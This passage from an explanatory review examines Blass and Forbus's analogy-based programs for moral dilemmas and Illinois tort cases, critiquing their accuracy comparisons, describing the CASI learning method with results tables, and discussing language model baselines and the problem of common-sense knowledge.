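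As the library grew, the share of correct answers rose and the share of trials without an answer fell. Wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but not significantly. Blass and Forbus report that the module was never more than 75% accurate. Their own exhaustive matching was significantly better with libraries of one to six cases. With seven cases the difference was not significant (p = 0.07), which they attribute to having only eight trials.

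Blass and Forbus write that the comparison covers "the same eight test cases". But the 2008 set also drew on Ritov and Baron, and Dehghani's dissertation lists the four dilemmas taken from them. One is the food convoy, and the others are about saving some fish species at the expense of others, trading an old-growth forest for a larger one, and withdrawing financial aid from a factory to help the workers of a bigger one.

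That leaves room for four of Waldmann and Dieterich's dilemmas, so the two sets share at most four. Even those four may have posed a different problem. *MoralDM* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the same program, counts Waldmann and Dieterich's material as four scenarios, not eight. In that paper, the program chooses between the two versions of a story, such as throwing the bomb or throwing the guest. The 2015 program gets each version separately and chooses between acting and doing nothing.

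Blass and Forbus may have rerun the old method on their own eight dilemmas, since they mention how many consistency checks it performed. But they attribute the 75% to the 2008 study, which used the mixed set.

The correlations are not comparable either. The 2015 paper cites Dehghani and colleagues' correlation of 0.97 between accuracy and library size, against 0.40 for the new program. Dehghani and colleagues calculated theirs from seven percentages, one for each library size, while Blass and Forbus used individual trials, which vary far more. With Dehghani and colleagues' method, the new program's correlation would be about 0.86.

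The old analogy module gave wrong answers in roughly a fifth of its trials. The new program cannot give a wrong answer as long as its rules describe the dilemma correctly, so this improvement does not depend on the choice of dilemmas. It is unclear how much accuracy the new consistency check adds, because between the two experiments the dilemmas changed, the rules began to supply facts about means and side effects, and the best single precedent replaced a vote among all similar ones. Running the old check on the eight dilemmas of 2015, with everything else in the new program unchanged, would isolate the new check's effect.

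## Later tests of the method on court cases

After the 2015 paper, Blass planned to teach a program one person's moral norms. The user would tell it a moral story in plain English, and the program would collect similar stories from other people. The user would then pick the ones that illustrated the same principle. The program would keep predicting the user's judgments until its predictions consistently matched them and its generalization stopped changing. This would have supplied what the 2015 argument about self-driving cars required.

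To follow such stories, the program needed common sense. In *Modeling Commonsense Reasoning via Analogical Chaining* (2016), Blass and Forbus had a program answer everyday questions by linking several analogies. One question was whether a mother had called an ambulance because her son had lost his cat or because he had fallen out of bed. Answering it required three pieces of knowledge: that falling out of bed hurts, that mothers love their sons, and that people call an ambulance when a loved one is hurt. The program answered six of seven questions. It missed the ambulance question until the researchers removed some unnecessary facts about who owned what. They had also chosen the questions and written most of the 32 pieces of knowledge to suit those questions.

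By 2018, Blass was studying for a joint degree in law and computer science and had turned to legal reasoning. In *Legal, Ethical, Customizable Artificial Intelligence*, Blass (2018) argued that ethics and judge-made law pose a similar problem because people can more easily illustrate their principles with cases than state them as rules. Court cases are also convenient for testing, since researchers can compare a program's conclusions with what judges later decided.

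The resulting dissertation, *Extracting and Applying Legal Rules from Precedent Cases* (Blass, 2023), acknowledges the part hand-written rules played in the 2015 program, describing its use of analogy as "built atop a base layer of first-principles reasoning". The dissertation is also more cautious about automation than the 2015 paper. Blass argues that programs should not replace judges or lawyers, and hopes instead to help people who cannot afford a lawyer understand their legal position.

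### Court cases without reasons

In *The Illinois Intentional Tort Qualitative Dataset* (2022), Blass and Forbus collected Illinois court decisions on torts, wrongs for which the victim can sue. The later experiments used 100 cases: 43 of trespass (entering property without permission), 40 of battery (harmful or offensive touching) and 17 of assault (threatening somebody). The courts found somebody liable in 71 of them. Blass and Forbus simplified the judges' accounts for their language system, as they had with the moral dilemmas, and wrote the outcomes in logic by hand.

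Blass left the judges' reasons out of the stored cases, partly because the language system could not handle the complicated sentences in which judges link facts to outcomes. He also left them out on principle. A legal rule is little more than a statement that certain facts lead to a certain outcome, so a test that supplied such statements would show only that the program could make them more abstract, not that it could discover them. The 2015 program had received such a statement with every solved dilemma.

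Judges can also be wrong about their own reasons. In Blass's made-up example, a court rules that Bob trespassed because he walked across Alex's land without permission and destroyed some begonias. A later court may decide that the begonias never mattered. Comparing many cases could show that they were irrelevant, whereas copying the first judge's explanation would not.

In 2022, Blass and Forbus reported in *Conclusion-Verified Analogical Schema Induction* that SAGE barely worked without reasons. Even with a similarity threshold of 0.1, far below the 0.8 that McLure and colleagues had used, it merged only 3 of the 29 trespass cases in which the court had found liability. With a threshold of 0.01, it merged more, but the generalizations did not capture what makes something a trespass.

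Two of the cases show why court cases can be hard to compare by analogy. In *Trout v. Bank of Belleville*, a motorcyclist rides into a bank's parking lot at night, hits a chain and dies. In *Conklin v. Newman*, somebody destroys a fence on a neighbour's land, and the neighbour's father later dies. A useful comparison would pair the motorcyclist with the person who destroyed the fence, since they are the trespassers. But one is the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and the cases share distracting details, since both plaintiffs own something and both stories include a death. When Blass and Forbus forced SME to pair the two outcomes, it paired the trespassers but not the facts that made them trespassers.

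### Merging cases only if the analogy recovers the outcome

Their remedy, Conclusion-Verified Analogical Schema Induction (CASI), replaces the similarity threshold with a test of whether the analogy is useful:

1. The program hides the outcome of a new case and searches its memory for similar cases.
2. It aligns the new case with a stored one and checks whether the candidate inferences include the hidden outcome.
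3. If they do, it restores the outcome and merges the two cases.
4. If not, it tries other alignments and then other stored cases. If none of them works, it stores the new case unmerged.

Blass and Forbus think CASI helps mainly by rejecting bad mergers, which leaves a case free to merge with a better match later. Like the 2015 consistency check, CASI's test examines what an analogy implies instead of relying on its score. But CASI checks analogies during learning, while the 2015 program ran its check when applying a precedent. Blass and Forbus do not present CASI as a model of human learning and know of no evidence that people learn concepts this way.

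To compare CASI with ordinary SAGE, they listed in advance the facts that each tort requires. A generalization about assault, for example, had to include a threat, the person who made it and the person threatened. They called a generalization correct if it contained every required fact, partial if it lacked one, and false if it lacked more than one.

| Tort | CASI: correct, partial, false | SAGE: correct, partial, false |
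|---|---|---|
| Trespass | 4, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 4 |
| Assault | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Battery | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 3 |

All the additional correct generalizations were about trespass. Descriptions of assault and battery nearly always contain a distinctive term for a threat or a touch, which SAGE can match. People can trespass by walking, driving or destroying a fence, and the terms for these actions also appear in descriptions of many other kinds of events.

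Even CASI did not produce a single rule of trespass. It divided 24 cases among nine generalizations, an average of fewer than three each, and left five cases unmerged. The program ignored facts with a probability below 0.6, but irrelevant details easily remained in such small generalizations, because a detail could survive if it occurred in both of two cases or in two of three. Blass and Forbus had also arranged the cases by hand to put similar ones together.

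Blass and Forbus next used the generalizations to judge new cases. If a new case has a counterpart for every fact in a generalization, the only candidate inference is the outcome, and the program finds liability. Any other candidate inference means the new case lacks one of those facts, so the program finds no liability. Because the generalizations still contained irrelevant details, they also tried ignoring one or two extra inferences.

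The best version ignored two and solved 58 of the 100 cases with CASI's generalizations, against 36 with SAGE's. But the program had up to six attempts at each case and checked each answer against the court's decision, which wouldn't be possible for an undecided case.

The figure of 36 is probably right, because the paper's breakdown by outcome and calculations from its precision figures both give that number. The breakdown by tort adds up to 44, but its entries for assault and battery are identical to those for CASI, which suggests a copying error.

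### Single cases, generalizations and rules

The following year, Blass and Forbus's *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning* compared three ways of using what CASI had learned. In the first, the program searched both generalizations and unmerged cases, including cases without liability, and adopted the outcome that the best analogy suggested. In the second, it used only generalizations of cases with liability and counted extra inferences, as in 2022. In the third, it turned each of these generalizations into a rule, with the shared facts as conditions and liability as the conclusion, and applied the rules by logic.

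The strict test required the program to identify who had done what to whom. The table shows how many cases each method solved.

| Method | First answer: all 100 | 71 with liability | 29 without | Six attempts: all 100 | 71 with liability | 29 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizations and single cases | 17 | 14 | 3 | 46 | 38 | 8 |
| Generalizations only, no extra inferences | 28 | 2 | 26 | 35 | 7 | 28 |
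| Generalizations only, one extra inference | 29 | 4 | 25 | 47 | 19 | 28 |
| Generalizations only, two extra inferences | 32 | 11 | 21 | 58 | 30 | 28 |
| Rules from generalizations | 47 | 23 | 24 | One answer only | | |

On the first answer, the rules did best and the method that included single cases did worst. With six attempts, the most tolerant generalizations-only method did best, with 58. The method that included single cases rose to 46, almost level with the rules.

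The totals overstate how well the generalization methods work, because these methods can solve a case without liability by failing to find a tort. A program that never found anybody liable would solve all 29 such cases, about as many as the generalizations-only methods solved in total on their first answer. The strictest of these methods recognised only 2 of the 71 cases with liability. Allowing six attempts made the cases without liability even easier, because the generalizations-only program got credit as soon as one of the six alignments produced too many extra inferences.

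In the 2022 tests, rules made from ordinary SAGE generalizations solved 48 cases, and rules made from CASI's generalizations solved 47. The SAGE rules solved every case without liability, but they solved four fewer cases with liability than the CASI rules did. As Blass and Forbus point out, a rule that captures the law badly may do well on cases without liability because it rarely applies.

On the 71 cases with liability, the method that included single cases beat every generalizations-only version, both on the first answer and with six attempts. It solved 17 cases on its first answer, 11 of them by analogy with a single unmerged case. In 2015, by contrast, adding single cases to the generalizations had made the program less reliable.

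The 2023 results support generalizing as a way to learn rules, because the rules, which did best on the first answer, came entirely from generalizations. The results do not show that single cases are better. Blass and Forbus did not test a program that used single cases alone, so they did not repeat the 2015 comparison. The methods they tested also differed in how they reached a decision and in whether they could use cases without liability.

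Retrieval was a problem again. The rules may have had an advantage because the program tried all of them, whereas an analogy depends on which case or generalization the program retrieves first. Blass and Forbus consider better retrieval one of the most promising improvements. Unlike the moral dilemmas used in 2015, the court cases contain no ready-made fact that the program can use to reject a bad analogy, which probably explains much of the drop in accuracy.

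Blass and Forbus also tested language models. LegalBERT, which was trained on legal text, chose the right answer from four options in 33 cases, compared with the 25 expected from guessing. GPT-J, which wrote its own answers, got 12 right on its first attempt and 52 when given six attempts. Both models were small even for 2023, and their scores don't show what current models can do.

### The problem of common sense

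Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019), in *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, argued that programs would probably remain unable to handle new kinds of cases by analogy. In one of their examples, *California v. Carney*, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the police could search a motor home without a warrant, as they could a car. One could compare the motor home to a car or a house, or its living area to a suitcase or a glove compartment. Choosing between these comparisons takes knowledge of how people use such things, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon thought it infeasible to write all of that knowledge down.

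They point to Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to record common sense by hand. After 13 years it contained almost a million general statements, but its developers had to add about 80,000 more for the first year of a single defence project. Much of the everyday knowledge in the Northwestern programs comes from Cyc.

The work on torts supports the objection. Blass and Forbus had to write 200 rules for everyday inferences, for example that somebody who climbs to a balcony is then on it. They concede that a program without such facts will either fail to learn legal concepts or learn the wrong ones.

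Even with these rules, gaps remained. In a pilot study for the dissertation, Blass had the program generate arguments for both sides of each case. It could not infer that an injury to an employee's arm is an injury to the employee. When arguing for the defence, it denied facts at random, and so produced claims that a piece of land was not real estate and that a death was not a death. The cases were not especially unusual, because Blass and Forbus had excluded any unrelated to earlier or later decisions.

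Language models have since weakened the part of the objection about everyday knowledge. The models of 2025 and 2026 learn such knowledge from text, so nobody has to write it down as logic. They can readily work out where somebody is after climbing to a balcony, or give reasons for treating a motor home as a vehicle or as a house. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also doubted that machine learning would help, but they had much simpler systems in mind, including one that explained its predictions with lists of frequent words such as "court" and "applicant". Blass and Forbus suggested using a language model to simplify court texts for their program. A current model could also supply the missing everyday facts and leave SME to compare the cases, which would help show how many failures came from missing knowledge and how many from poor retrieval.

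But more knowledge would not settle every case. The judges in *Carney* disagreed about which comparison was right, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue that such questions have no correct answer until a court decides them. The eight moral dilemmas have agreed answers, but they would be a poor test of whether a current language model follows double effect, because they have been in print since 2007 and a model may have learned the answers from the study. New stories modelled on the looped track, which distinguishes double effect from intervention myopia, would be more informative.
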